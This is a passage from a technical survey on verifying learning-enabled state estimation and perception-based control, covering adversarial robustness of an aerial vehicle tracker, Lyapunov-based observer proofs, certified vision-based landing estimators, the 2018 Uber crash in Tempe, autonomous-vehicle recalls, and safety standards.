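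Adding up the sizes of the separate changes is itself a simplification. The network receives the current frame and the three before it, so a change to one frame remains part of its input for the next three steps. An attacker might therefore hide a vehicle several times with a smaller total change than the sum suggests. The windows around two nearby vehicles can also overlap, so a change in the shared area affects both.

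The resilience value has a different weakness. The formula uses the largest deviation during the attack, but the published values include later steps. In five of the six tracks that never recover, the largest deviation equals the final one. The figure of 53.65 therefore describes how far apart the two vehicles were when the recording ended. The deviation just after the attack may have been much smaller, and a longer recording could have given a higher figure.

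Huang and colleagues suggest that the tracker will recover if a defender can keep the largest deviation at or below 30.51. This is true of the 17 tracks. But measuring the deviation requires the original track, which nobody has while the system is in use. A small deviation at one moment also doesn't show that the tracker will recover, since the tracks that end far away must have started close to the target.

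The results apply to one target in one recorded scene. The experiments used tracks of at most 20 steps, with attacks lasting only a few frames, and the number of tracks would soon become unmanageable for longer attacks. The attacker can only hide vehicles. The model excludes detections of nonexistent vehicles, and Huang and colleagues leave out errors in a vehicle's position because they consider the detector well protected against them. They also assume that the filter works correctly, and mention faults in its matrices as a subject for later research.

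The sizes of these attacks also do not show directly how much weather or lighting would affect the tracker. An attacker picks the most effective change of a given size, and random noise of the same size would rarely hide a vehicle. But a cloud's shadow can change an image far more than any of these attacks.

The infinite cost for the improved design also means less than it may suggest. The monitor removes a track by raising an alarm, so the operator learns that something is wrong but may still lose the vehicle. Ordinary traffic could set off the same alarm without any attack. The detector finds only moving objects, so a car waiting at a red light soon becomes part of the background, and the filter then misses it in frame after frame.

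### From the first papers to the 2024 article

The same tracker appeared in two shorter papers. *Reliability Validation of Learning Enabled Vehicle Tracking* (2020) defines the tracker as reliable on a series of images if no attack on its networks can move the track by more than a set limit. *Practical Verification of Neural Network Enabled State Estimation System for Robotics* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) introduced the graph with costs. It covers only robustness, against an attacker who must go unnoticed, and the longer study added resilience.

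Huang and colleagues revised the longer study three times between 2020 and March 2024, and a journal published it as *Formal verification of robustness and resilience of learning-enabled state estimation systems* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024). The results for the scene with 17 tracks stayed the same. They first described the method as independent of any particular attack algorithm, but in the last version they acknowledge that the costs depend on the algorithm. Both statements are correct because the search works with any list of costs, but its result depends on that list.

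The last version also points to follow-up work by Bensalem and co-authors. In 2020, Huang and colleagues named two main open problems besides better recovery. One was whether their definitions would suit other kinds of learning-enabled systems. The other was speed, because they had analysed the tracker offline, and a network of hundreds or thousands of components would need a much lighter method that runs during operation.

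## Estimators inside control loops: what has been verified since 2020

Most robots filter their measurements and act on the result. The aerial tracker had a Kalman filter but did not steer anything, and the TaxiNet system steered an aircraft without a filter. Since about 2020, researchers have proved guarantees for a few control loops that do both, but the systems are small, and each proof leaves out something that real estimators must handle, such as sensor noise or missed detections.

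### Following the true state and the estimate together

If a controller receives the true state, a safety proof only has to track that state. If the controller receives an estimate instead, the proof has to track the true state and the estimate together, because the controller computes its command from the estimate, but safety depends on the true state.

The one-variable loop from the discussion of ARCH-COMP shows the difference. Let x again be the distance from the target, but let the controller use an estimate of x, so that it moves the system by −0.5 times the estimate. The estimator predicts the effect of this move and then corrects its estimate by 0.6 times the gap between the measured and the estimated position. Let e be the estimate minus the true value. If the measurements are exact, then:

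new x = 0.5x − 0.5e

new e = 0.4e

If the system is on target but the estimate is wrong by 1, the controller moves the system off target, to −0.5. The error still shrinks at every step, and its equation does not contain x, so engineers can analyse the error first and the system afterwards.

A Kalman filter has the same convenient property if its model is linear and it receives every measurement. In the notation of the aerial tracker, its error follows the equation

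eₖ = (I − KₖH)(F eₖ₋₁ − wₖ) + Kₖvₖ

where wₖ is the disturbance to the motion and vₖ is the measurement error. Since the gain Kₖ does not depend on the measured values, engineers can compute every gain before the system starts. Real estimators lose this property in several ways:

- **Missed detections.** When the filter skips a correction, the error follows a different equation for that step. Over 20 frames, there are more than a million possible sequences of hits and misses, each with its own gains.
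- **Gating.** Whether the filter accepts a detection depends on the estimate and the covariance, so a tiny change in either can switch the filter from one equation to another.
- **Nonlinear models.** The extended Kalman filter, a common choice for nonlinear motion, approximates curves by straight lines at the current estimate. Its matrices therefore depend on the estimate, and so does the covariance.
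- **Learned filters.** A network that computes the correction may have a memory of its own, which the analysis also has to follow.

In such cases, the analysis may have to include the covariance. For a quadrotor with 12 state variables, the true state and the estimate make 24 variables, and the symmetric covariance matrix adds 78 independent entries, for a total of 102. The quadrotor in ARCH-COMP, whose controller receives the true state, has only 12 variables, and one program still needed almost an hour to verify it.

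### A Lyapunov function for the state and the error

With a Lyapunov function, a verifier doesn't have to follow sets of states step by step. The function assigns every state a number that is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else. If this number shrinks at every step, the system approaches the goal, so the verifier only has to check a single step, as in the cersyve benchmark.

In the one-variable loop with an estimator, the Lyapunov function has to include the estimation error e as well as the state x. The function x² is not enough, because it rises from 0 to 0.25 when the system starts on target with an estimate that is wrong by 1. The sum x² + e² falls from 1 to 0.41 in the same step, and it falls by at least 40% in every step from any other starting point.

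Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, applied this idea to nonlinear systems with neural networks. Control engineers call a state estimator of this kind an observer. Theirs predicts the next state from the equations of motion, and a network then corrects the prediction using the gap between the actual and the expected sensor reading. The method works as follows:

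1. They train the controller, the observer and the Lyapunov function V together. During training, a fast search looks for violations of the conditions below, and the training adjusts the networks to remove them.
2. They choose a box of states and errors, and a threshold ρ.
3. After training, α,β-CROWN checks every point in the box. Either V is at least ρ there, or V shrinks by a fixed percentage in the next step and the system stays in the box.

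If the check succeeds, a system that starts in the box with V below ρ approaches the goal, and its estimate approaches the true state. Earlier methods required V to shrink everywhere in the box, even at points from which the controller might not be able to recover. Yang and colleagues found that this stricter condition always failed for their quadrotor.

| System | What the controller receives | Dimensions | Verification time |
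|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Full state | 2 | 33 seconds |
| Pendulum | Measured angle and estimated state | 4 | 94 seconds |
| Quadrotor moving in a plane | Full state | 6 | 1.1 hours |
| Quadrotor moving in a plane | Six lidar distances and estimated state | 8 | 8.9 hours |

The times aren't directly comparable, because the systems with an observer also had different networks and much smaller boxes. For the pendulum, the box was about a tenth as wide in angle and speed, but verification took nearly three times as long. The quadrotor with lidar only has to hold its height, so its horizontal position is not part of the problem. Its box covers starts within 10 centimetres of the target height, with a height estimate that is off by at most 5 centimetres. In simulation, it also recovered from an error of 50 centimetres, which the proof does not cover.

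The proof assumes that only the starting conditions are uncertain, so it excludes sensor noise and wind. With noise, the Lyapunov function could not keep shrinking to zero. If each measurement in the one-variable loop may be wrong by up to 0.1, the estimation error eventually stays within 0.1 but never settles at zero. A proof for a noisy system would instead have to show that the system stays near the goal.

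Yang and colleagues describe their work as the first to give formal guarantees for neural controllers and observers together in general nonlinear systems. The claim depends on the word "general", because *Neural Observer with Lyapunov Stability Guarantee for Uncertain Nonlinear Systems* (2022) had already treated linear systems and two classes of nonlinear ones.

The number of dimensions remains the main obstacle. *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (2024), which builds on the same formulation, notes that a system with an observer has more inputs to verify and an additional network. Verifiers are getting faster, and the α,β-CROWN team says in the report by Kaulen and colleagues that a new technique cut the running time on neural Lyapunov functions by more than half. But each additional state variable adds two dimensions, the variable and its estimation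 error, so it multiplies the number of pieces by four if the verifier has to halve the range of every dimension even once.

### Camera errors that grow away from the training data

The proofs for the pendulum and the quadrotor use exact formulas for what the sensors measure. When the sensor is a camera with a perception network, engineers have to make an assumption about its errors.

A Kalman filter assumes that measurement errors follow a Gaussian distribution. Because this distribution is unbounded, a proof covering every possible error would have to allow for a measurement that is wrong by any amount. Worst-case methods therefore cut the distribution off. If a sensor takes 25 independent readings a second, errors beyond three standard deviations occur about every 15 seconds, and errors beyond five about every 19 hours. The higher cut-off is more realistic but enlarges the sets of states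 that the proof must cover.

In *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control*, Dean, Matni and colleagues (2019) assume that perception error is small near the training data and grows at a limited rate with distance from it. They make this assumption instead of treating the error as Gaussian, which they consider clearly wrong. This creates a circular problem, because the error stays small only if the system stays near the training data, which it does only if the error is small.

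They resolve it with two inequalities. Let D be the system's largest distance from the states in the training data, and let E be the largest perception error:

E ≤ R + S·D

D ≤ D₀ + φ·E

R is the error on the training data, and S is the rate at which the error grows with distance. D₀ is how far the system would stray even with perfect perception, and φ is how strongly the controller amplifies perception errors. Substituting the first inequality into the second gives

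D ≤ (D₀ + φR) ÷ (1 − Sφ)

provided that Sφ is less than 1. The result must also lie within the distance for which S is valid.

For example, suppose the error is 0.1 metres on the training data and grows by 0.2 metres for every metre the system moves away from that data, and the system would stray by 0.5 metres with perfect perception. If φ is 2, the system stays within about 1.2 metres of the training data. If φ is 4, the bound rises to 4.5 metres. At φ = 5 there is no bound, because a deviation can cause an error large enough to sustain it. Engineers can therefore obtain a guarantee by making the controller react less strongly to its measurements, though it may follow the planned path less closely.

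This caution is sometimes unavoidable. Dean and colleagues describe a class of systems in which, if φ exceeds its limit, some error function with slope S can make the target unstable.

The tests used artificial images of a white circle and dashboard images from the CARLA simulator. The CARLA tests used both a convolutional network trained on about 30,000 images and a method that matches visual features with a stored map. The robust controllers kept the system near the training data. Standard controllers, including one that combined a Kalman filter with linear feedback, let it drift away until perception failed. A Kalman filter is designed for noise that doesn't depend on the state, but the perception errors grew as the system moved away from familiar positions.

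Even with the CARLA images, the controlled system moved much more simply than a car. It was a point with a position and a velocity along each of two axes, and its equations were linear and exactly known. The rate S is also an estimate, which Dean and colleagues obtained by taking the largest rate observed in samples around the training data and adding a margin that depends on further assumptions about smoothness. The number of samples this requires grows exponentially with the number of state variables. The main analysis also assumes that the image depends only on the system's state, so a change in the weather could invalidate the bound even if the system did not move.

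*Certainty Equivalent Perception-Based Control* (2020) takes a related approach, treating the learned perception as a virtual sensor whose error stays within a fixed limit over a certain range of positions, and restricting the planned path so that the system cannot leave this range. In *Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems*, Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues (2025) note that such uniform limits work in fairly constant surroundings but become too restrictive when conditions vary. Perception contracts, like those for lane keeping, can allow different amounts of error in different states.

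### Certified positions from single images

If the camera looks at an object of known shape, geometry can provide an error bound. *Certified Vision-based State Estimation for Autonomous Landing Systems using Reachability Analysis* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2023) uses this approach to estimate an aircraft's position relative to a runway from images in which each pixel is either on or off.

1. They divide the aircraft's possible states into regions. For each region, a program computes in advance all the pixels where the runway could appear.
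2. When a new image arrives, the system keeps only the pixels that belong to a given region and checks whether they form the lines of a runway seen from there. It repeats this for every region.
3. The region that matches gives a set of possible states for the aircraft.
4. A conventionally trained network also estimates the state. If its estimate lies inside the set, the system uses it. If not, the system uses the centre of the set.

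The guarantee therefore doesn't require verifying the trained network. The geometric check limits the damage a wrong estimate can do, much as a shield limits a controller's commands.

However, this assumes that nothing else in the image looks like a runway and that no noise affects the pixels around the runway's outline. A parallel runway could violate the first assumption, and heavy rain could violate the second.

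The experiment used a model runway 20 centimetres wide and 30 centimetres long. The 27 regions covered a range of 20 centimetres in height and distance and about 11 degrees in pitch, with the camera always on the centre line. Preparing the regions took about nine hours. Santa Cruz and Shoukry recorded 1,320 images and describe two in detail, with errors of 0.078 and 0.045. Both errors were below the guaranteed limit, for which they give a formula but no numerical value.

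In *Perception with Guarantees*, Ladner, Shoukry and Althoff (2026) extended the idea to the full pose (three coordinates and three angles). Their program also starts with precomputed regions and discards those that could not have produced the image. It then uses the positions of the object's corners to narrow down the rest.

The computed set contained the true pose for all 100 simulated landing poses with each type of runway marking, and for all 138 real images of a road sign. In the simulations, the set covered between 0.16% and 0.64% of the possible poses on average, depending on the marking. For the real images, it covered 5.5%, or 1.2% after noise removal.

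Because these percentages measure volume in six dimensions, they make the estimates look more precise than they are. If uncertainty shrank equally in every dimension, a set with 0.16% of the volume would still cover about a third of the range of each coordinate and angle. In the landing simulation, where the distance varied by 300 metres, that would leave about 100 metres of uncertainty. In practice, the method locates the camera more precisely when it is close to the object.

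The computation took two to three seconds per image. An airliner landing at 70 metres per second travels 140 to 210 metres in that time. Ladner and colleagues expect a faster programming language and a graphics processor to speed it up. Their guarantee also holds only if the object is clearly visible and noise never switches off pixels along its edges.

Both landing estimators calculate the position from a single image, without using earlier ones. Ladner and colleagues suggest using their sets in a set-based observer, which replaces the Kalman filter's estimate and covariance with a set of possible states. For example, if the equations of motion place an obstacle between 38.5 and 39.5 metres away, and the image places it between 38.8 and 40, the distance must be between 38.8 and 39.5. Such an observer does not assume Gaussian noise, but one image that violates the method's assumptions could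 remove the true distance from the set.

*Verification and Validation of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2024) comes closer to a complete loop. It reports reachability analyses of an air taxi that detects its landing pad by camera, including a scenario with another aircraft nearby. In the computed sets of states, the aircraft landed on the pad without hitting obstacles. However, the researchers had manually excluded some instances because these did not reflect how the real vehicle behaves.

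### How estimators absorb errors and how they amplify them

A proof that bounds every perception error separately may be too pessimistic, because an estimator can filter out many of these errors. But a few errors at the wrong moments can do lasting damage, so a low error rate does not guarantee safety. Attacks on trackers provide evidence of both effects.

Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, studied the multi-object trackers that automated cars use to follow surrounding vehicles and pedestrians. They found that attacks aimed only at the object detector must succeed more than 98% of the time to affect tracking, a rate no existing attack achieved.

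A tracker can tolerate a detector that misses most frames if it keeps predicting an object's path during the gaps. Suppose it does so for up to 30 missed frames. A detector that misses 90% of frames independently would miss 30 in a row only about 4% of the time. At a miss rate of 98%, this rises to 55%.

When Jia and colleagues designed an attack that accounted for the tracker, however, it succeeded nearly every time and needed only three attacked frames on average. Attacks on the detector alone succeeded at most 25% of the time with that few frames. The tests used recorded driving data. Two missed detections could also be enough to make the aerial tracker follow the wrong car.

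The timing of the errors matters as well as their number, as with the two detectors that each miss 1% of frames. Accidental errors are less likely than deliberate ones to fall at the worst moments, but a proof that covers all possible errors has to cover errors at those moments too.

Combining several sensors limits the effect of a fault in one of them, but the amount of protection can change during operation. Suppose a car estimates its position from a precise sensor, with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, and an imprecise one, with a standard deviation of 1 metre. If the imprecise sensor is wrong by 2 metres, a filter that weights each sensor by the inverse of its variance moves its estimate by only about 2 centimetres. If the precise sensor temporarily becomes as uncertain as the other, the filter weights them equally and the same fault moves the estimate by 1 metre. *Drift with Devil*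 (2020) examines the security of this kind of localisation in automated cars when an attacker falsifies satellite positioning signals.

### Finding faults while the system runs

Engineers can also look for estimation errors during operation. A perception contract is of limited use for this because, as Mitra and colleagues point out, checking an estimate against it requires the true state, which the system does not have. A monitor can instead check whether different parts of the perception system agree.

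*Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) presents a fault monitor for complete perception systems. The monitor treats each module as a black box and represents the modules, their outputs and the available consistency tests as a graph. It then works out which faults could explain the test results. One of its algorithms looks for the smallest set of faults that explains them.

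Suppose a car has a lidar detector, a camera detector and a fusion module that combines their results. The lidar detector and the fusion module report a cyclist, but the camera detector does not. A single fault in the camera detector would explain this disagreement, while any other explanation needs at least two faults. With only two detectors, a disagreement would reveal a fault but not which detector had it.

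Antonante and colleagues derive limits on how many faults a given set of tests can identify, and these limits depend on how much redundancy the system has. For example, if all the modules miss a cyclist, their outputs agree, so comparing them does not reveal the fault.

In simulated drives with Apollo, Baidu's driving software, the monitor typically needed less than five milliseconds. In some realistic scenarios, it detected a failure early enough to stop the car before an accident. However, the guarantees cover only how well the monitor identifies faults, not whether the car is safe.

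### Is state estimation still neglected?

State estimation has received more attention since Huang and colleagues found apparently no earlier work on verifying learning-enabled versions of it, but most of the results cover only part of the problem:

| Work | Uses camera images | Carries information from one step to the next | Controls the motion | Perception or sensor errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
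| Huang and colleagues (aerial tracker) | Yes | Yes | No | Missed detections |
| Dean and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Bounded near the training data |
| Yang and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes | None |
| Santa Cruz and Shoukry | Yes | No | No | Noise away from the runway's outline |
| Ladner and colleagues | Yes | No | No | Limited pixel noise, with no missing edges |

Dean and colleagues come closest to verifying a complete loop, but they consider only linear motion and do not cover missed detections or the choice between several detected objects. They also note that much robotics research on combining cameras with motion sensors in an extended Kalman filter covers estimation but not the use of the estimates for control.

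Two recent publications suggest that the gap persists. In their 2025 survey, Mitra and colleagues describe a typical vision-based system with a camera, a perception network, a controller and a physical machine. It has no filter between the network and the controller, so the network's output is the state estimate. They simplified the system on purpose, so the missing filter doesn't prove that nobody works on filters, but it does indicate what researchers in the field focus on. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues still called formal guarantees for a pose estimated from an image alone "largely unexplored". These are specialists' descriptions of their field, not counts of publications, and they provide little evidence about learned Kalman filters in particular.

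Verifying the aerial tracker would take much more work if a controller used its estimates to make a drone follow the vehicle. The analysis would need a model of the camera, as for TaxiNet. It would also have to keep track of the drone's true state, along with the estimate and covariance, for every possible sequence of missed and mistaken detections.

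## The 2018 Tempe crash and what standards ask of the whole system

On 18 March 2018, an automated test car hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's radar had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The perception software repeatedly mislabelled her, but this led to a collision only because of how the rest of the system handled the labels and braked, and how the company supervised the test. Later recalls of driverless cars involved similar problems. The main safety standards address these problems with structured arguments and tests, and none requires a formal proof.

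### From detection to impact

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents without assigning blame, reconstructed the crash from the car's own data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had added its own driving software, a lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras. The software drove, and one employee sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The software handled each detected object as follows:

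1. It labelled the object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other".
2. It assigned a goal that depended on the label. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would usually get the goal of continuing along that lane. Objects labelled "other" had no goal, and the software treated them as stationary. Pedestrians away from a crosswalk had no goal either, but the software could still predict from their speed that they would cross, provided it labelled them as pedestrians continuously.
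3. It combined the goal with the object's earlier positions to predict a path.
4. If the label changed, it discarded the earlier positions and started again.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
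| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software never labelled the woman as a pedestrian. Until 1.5 seconds before the impact, each time it changed her label, it predicted that she would stay where she was. When a label lasted, it predicted that she would move parallel to the car. At 1.5 seconds, it planned to steer around her on the right. At 1.2 seconds, the label changed to "bicycle" again, and this time the software predicted a path in the car's lane, but it was too late to steer around her.

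The discarded positions were enough to predict the conflict. At 5.6 seconds before impact, the woman was about 3 metres from the kerb of the central median. At 3.9 seconds, she had just entered the left lane, which begins about 6 metres from that kerb, based on the road's dimensions. She was crossing at roughly 1.8 metres per second. The left lane is 4.1 metres wide, so at that speed she would reach the car's lane 2.3 seconds later, 1.6 seconds before impact. In the recorded data, she was partly in that lane at 1.5 seconds. A filter that assumes constant velocity, like the one in the aerial tracker, can do this calculation without a label.

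However, keeping an object's earlier positions might not have been enough in Uber's design. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the label "vehicle" had lasted for 0.3 seconds, so the software had some history, but it still predicted movement along the lane. It evidently gave more weight to the assigned goal than to the sideways motion. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changes and to allow for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk.

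### Would tests of the detector have revealed the faults?

| Link in the chain | Robustness proof for the detector | Neuron coverage of the detector | A check that could have revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The labels were wrong and kept changing | Only with a suitable input | Not reliably | Running the detector on recordings of people pushing bicycles |
| The software discarded earlier positions | No | No | Giving the tracker an object whose label changes |
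| Nobody had included crossing the road as a pedestrian's goal | No | No | Simulating a pedestrian away from a crosswalk |
| The braking rules ruled out hard braking | No | No | Simulating a hazard that the software recognises late |
| The operator was looking away | No | No | Reviewing video from inside the car |

A robustness proof would have helped little, even with the labels. Between 5.2 and 4.2 seconds before impact, the car travelled 20 metres, so the sensor data changed by far more than the small ε that such a proof covers. A network could be robust around both inputs and still label them differently. The frequent label changes suggest that some inputs lay close to a boundary between labels, where an attempted proof would have failed and alerted engineers to the problem. But an engineer would first have had to choose a person pushing a bicycle as the test input, and running the network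 on that input would have revealed the wrong label without a proof.

The other faults lay outside the detector. A better detector could have hidden them, because the software would have kept the woman's earlier positions if the detector had consistently labeled her "pedestrian". The faults would then have remained hidden in the software until the detector gave some other object inconsistent labels.

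### Braking rules that worked as designed

Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision would require the car to decelerate at more than 7 metres per second squared, or to change its deceleration at more than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, the software held back braking for one second while it checked whether the hazard was real. The operator could take over during that second, but the software gave no alert. If braking within the two limits could still prevent a collision after the delay, the car braked as hard as the limits allowed. Otherwise, the software sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually, rather than braking hard to make the impact less severe.

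Uber told investigators that it had introduced the one-second delay because of concern about false alarms, which could make the car brake violently for no reason. But the delay was not the main obstacle. When the emergency began, 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was 21 or 22 metres away from the place where it hit the woman. Rough calculations for that distance give these impact speeds:

| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Speed at impact (mph) |
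|---|---|
| As it happened | 39 |
| No delay, but both of Uber's limits still in force | 31 to 35 |
| No delay, and braking force allowed to build up four times as fast | About 23 |
| Immediate full braking, at the 0.92 g that police measured for this car and road | Close to 0 |

Removing the delay alone would have made little difference, because under the second limit the car needed up to 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum permitted braking. After the crash, Uber removed the delay, raised this limit to 20 metres per second cubed, and allowed the car to brake hard to reduce the severity of an impact. The calculations assume that the woman would have been in the same place, but a slower car would have given her more time to walk out of its path.

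The software reported no sensor or system failure during the drive. It obeyed Uber's braking rules, so a proof that it did would have succeeded. To expose the problem, engineers would have needed a specification for the whole car, such as a maximum speed at which it may hit a pedestrian visible from 100 metres away. Verifying the whole system against the wrong specification would also have missed the problem.

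The Volvo also had its own emergency braking system, which could have served as a runtime backup, but Uber had it switched off whenever its own software was driving. Both companies said that the two sets of radars could interfere with each other and that the brake module had no rule for choosing between two commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's path. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. These simulations assumed ideal sensors, and Volvo's stated limit for the pedestrian function was 43 miles per hour, slightly below the car's speed for most of the approach. A track test by Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, supports the result. An unmodified car either avoided a dummy with a bicycle or slowed considerably before hitting it.

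### The operator and the company

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road, not the software, as the probable cause of the crash. It found that she was distracted by her phone, which was streaming a television programme. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone. In the three minutes before the crash, she looked down 23 times. The last glance began about six seconds before the impact and ended about one second before it. She started to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian.

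An attentive operator could probably have prevented the collision. Street lights lit the road, and nothing blocked the view. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and start to respond.

It also considers this kind of inattention predictable. Research in aviation, air traffic control and industrial monitoring has found that people watch automated systems poorly and are worse at detecting failures when failures are rare. Improving the software can therefore make the human backup less reliable. A safety estimate that multiplies the software's failure rate by a fixed operator failure rate would omit this effect.

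Uber had weakened the human backup in other ways. Until autumn 2017, each car carried two employees, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events. Uber then gave both tasks to a single operator, which allowed it to run more test cars. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. From April 2017 to February 2018, the company found 18 operators who had broken its phone rules, usually after someone reported a possible violation. Uber had no safety division, no formal safety plan, and no manager whose sole job was to assess the risks of testing on public roads.

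The NTSB lists Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors, and traces both to an inadequate safety culture. It also lists Arizona's insufficient oversight and the pedestrian's decision to cross outside a crosswalk, possibly under the influence of methamphetamine. But Uber knew that pedestrians cross outside crosswalks, since it trained operators to expect it.

Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times before the crash. If these had been independent drives by the software alone, with no fatal failures, one could be 95% confident that such failures happened on fewer than one drive in 17,000. But operators could take over in dangerous situations, so the record applies to the software and the operators together. It also covers several versions of the software and the change from two employees in each car to one.

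### Recalls of driverless cars

Driverless taxis have no operator on board to correct a wrong prediction. On 23 March 2023, a driverless Cruise taxi ran into the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco. According to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the car had detected both sections of the bus as the bus pulled out of a stop. The rear section then hid the front one, and the bus began to slow down. The software kept predicting that the hidden front section would move forward and pull the rear section with it, so the car braked too late. The software on all 300 cars in the fleet had this fault, which Cruise had introduced in January and corrected two days after the crash.

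Uber's software discarded information that was still useful, and Cruise's relied on outdated information, so a rule that simply keeps more or less history would not prevent both failures. The estimator also has to account for how uncertain an old observation has become, as a Kalman filter does when it increases its error estimate after a missed detection.

Waymo, another driverless-taxi company, issued a recall after two of its cars hit the same pickup in Phoenix in December 2023. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle, so that it stuck out into the next lane. The first car mispredicted the pickup's motion and touched it, and the second hit it several minutes later. Nobody was hurt. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), which covers 444 cars, calls such a combination of vehicles exceptionally rare. But all the cars ran affected software, so once the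 pickup was on the road, one failure made another more likely. An average failure rate would not reveal this dependence, just as it would not for the detector that misses every frame of some approaches.

Several recalls from 2025 and 2026 also concern what the software did after detection:

- **School buses.** Waymo's cars had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, the company changed how the software predicts the intentions of other road users. Some cars that had stopped for a school bus then computed that they were in its way, and drove on while its lights were flashing or its stop arm was out. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) covers 3,067 cars and mentions 12 traffic citations but no collisions. The feature had not caused this behaviour before the new prediction method arrived.
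- **Flooded roads.** In April 2026, an empty Waymo car detected flood water that it might not be able to cross, on a road with a 40 mph limit. It slowed down but did not stop. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) covers 3,791 cars. As an interim remedy, the company kept its cars away from faster roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding.
- **A person beside the car.** Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) describes a fault in which a stopped or very slow car could lose track of somebody lying next to it and drive off.
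- **Overconfident predictions.** A Zoox car collided with another car in Las Vegas in April 2025. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) attributes the fault to "an inaccurately confident prediction" at speeds above 40 miles per hour. NHTSA (2025), the US road safety regulator, adds that the fault could occur when another vehicle slowly approached at a right angle and stopped.

Detection faults also lead to recalls. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) concerns software that might not detect heavy smoke. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) concerns cars that entered motorway construction zones because they did not recognise the zones, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both. In one day, seven cars drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area.

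These recalls establish that correct detection is not enough to make a car safe, and the flood case is the clearest example. They also show that changing one module can create a fault in the behaviour of the whole car, so an earlier system test may no longer apply after an update. The recalls do not show how often each kind of fault occurs, because the companies write the descriptions themselves and a fault appears only if somebody has noticed it and judged it serious enough.

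### What regulators and standards ask for

In 2018, Uber's test car met every applicable federal safety standard, but those standards did not cover its driving software. Uber could also switch off the Volvo's emergency braking without violating them, because no standard required a car to have it. The regulator, NHTSA, had published guidance on 12 areas of safety for automated driving and invited developers to submit voluntary self-assessments, which it did not evaluate. By late 2019, 16 companies had submitted one, while 62 had a permit to test in California. The NTSB recommended making the self-assessments compulsory and having NHTSA evaluate them.

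The recalls show how NHTSA deals with complete systems after something has gone wrong. In May 2026, it opened an investigation into Avride, another developer of automated cars, after 21 reported incidents. It set out to examine how the whole driving system performed, including technical and operational causes and existing safeguards. A recall followed, and according to Avride's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026), the software could make inaccurate sideways manoeuvres "with high confidence". This kind of investigation rightly covers the whole system, but it relies on incidents that have already happened on public roads.

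Voluntary standards call for evidence earlier. ISO 21448, published by the International Organization for Standardization in 2022, covers hazards that arise even though nothing has broken, for example because a sensor has limited range or the designers overlooked a situation. The Tempe crash fits this description. Developers who follow the standard must look for hazardous scenarios, including ones they do not yet know about, and show by analysis and testing that the remaining risk is acceptable.

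UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, calls for a safety case, which is a structured argument that supports every claim with evidence and reasoning. For Uber's car, one claim might have been that it does not hit a pedestrian who crosses away from a crosswalk. That claim would depend on others about detection, tracking, prediction and braking. A reviewer could then have asked what happens to the tracking when the system changes its label for the pedestrian. But the argument covers only the hazards its developer lists, and a developer who never considers changing labels may not include a claim about them.

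ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, is more specific about machine learning in road vehicles. It calls for developers to base requirements for the learned component on the safety of the vehicle and to support those requirements with evidence about data, training and testing. In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency published guidance on machine learning in 2021, extended it in 2024, and opened a consultation on more detailed specifications in late 2025. The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE began work in 2019 on a joint process for developing and certifying aircraft products that contain machine learning.

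None of these documents requires a formal proof of the whole system for approval. A developer can use formal analysis as evidence for a particular claim, alongside simulation, road or flight tests, and operating records.

### Why the evidence comes mainly from tests

The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, explain in *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) why verification of learned components has to rely on testing. Conventional components have a written functional specification, while a learned component has a set of training examples, which is always incomplete. Methods for proving robustness cover only narrow classes of changes and do not scale to large networks.

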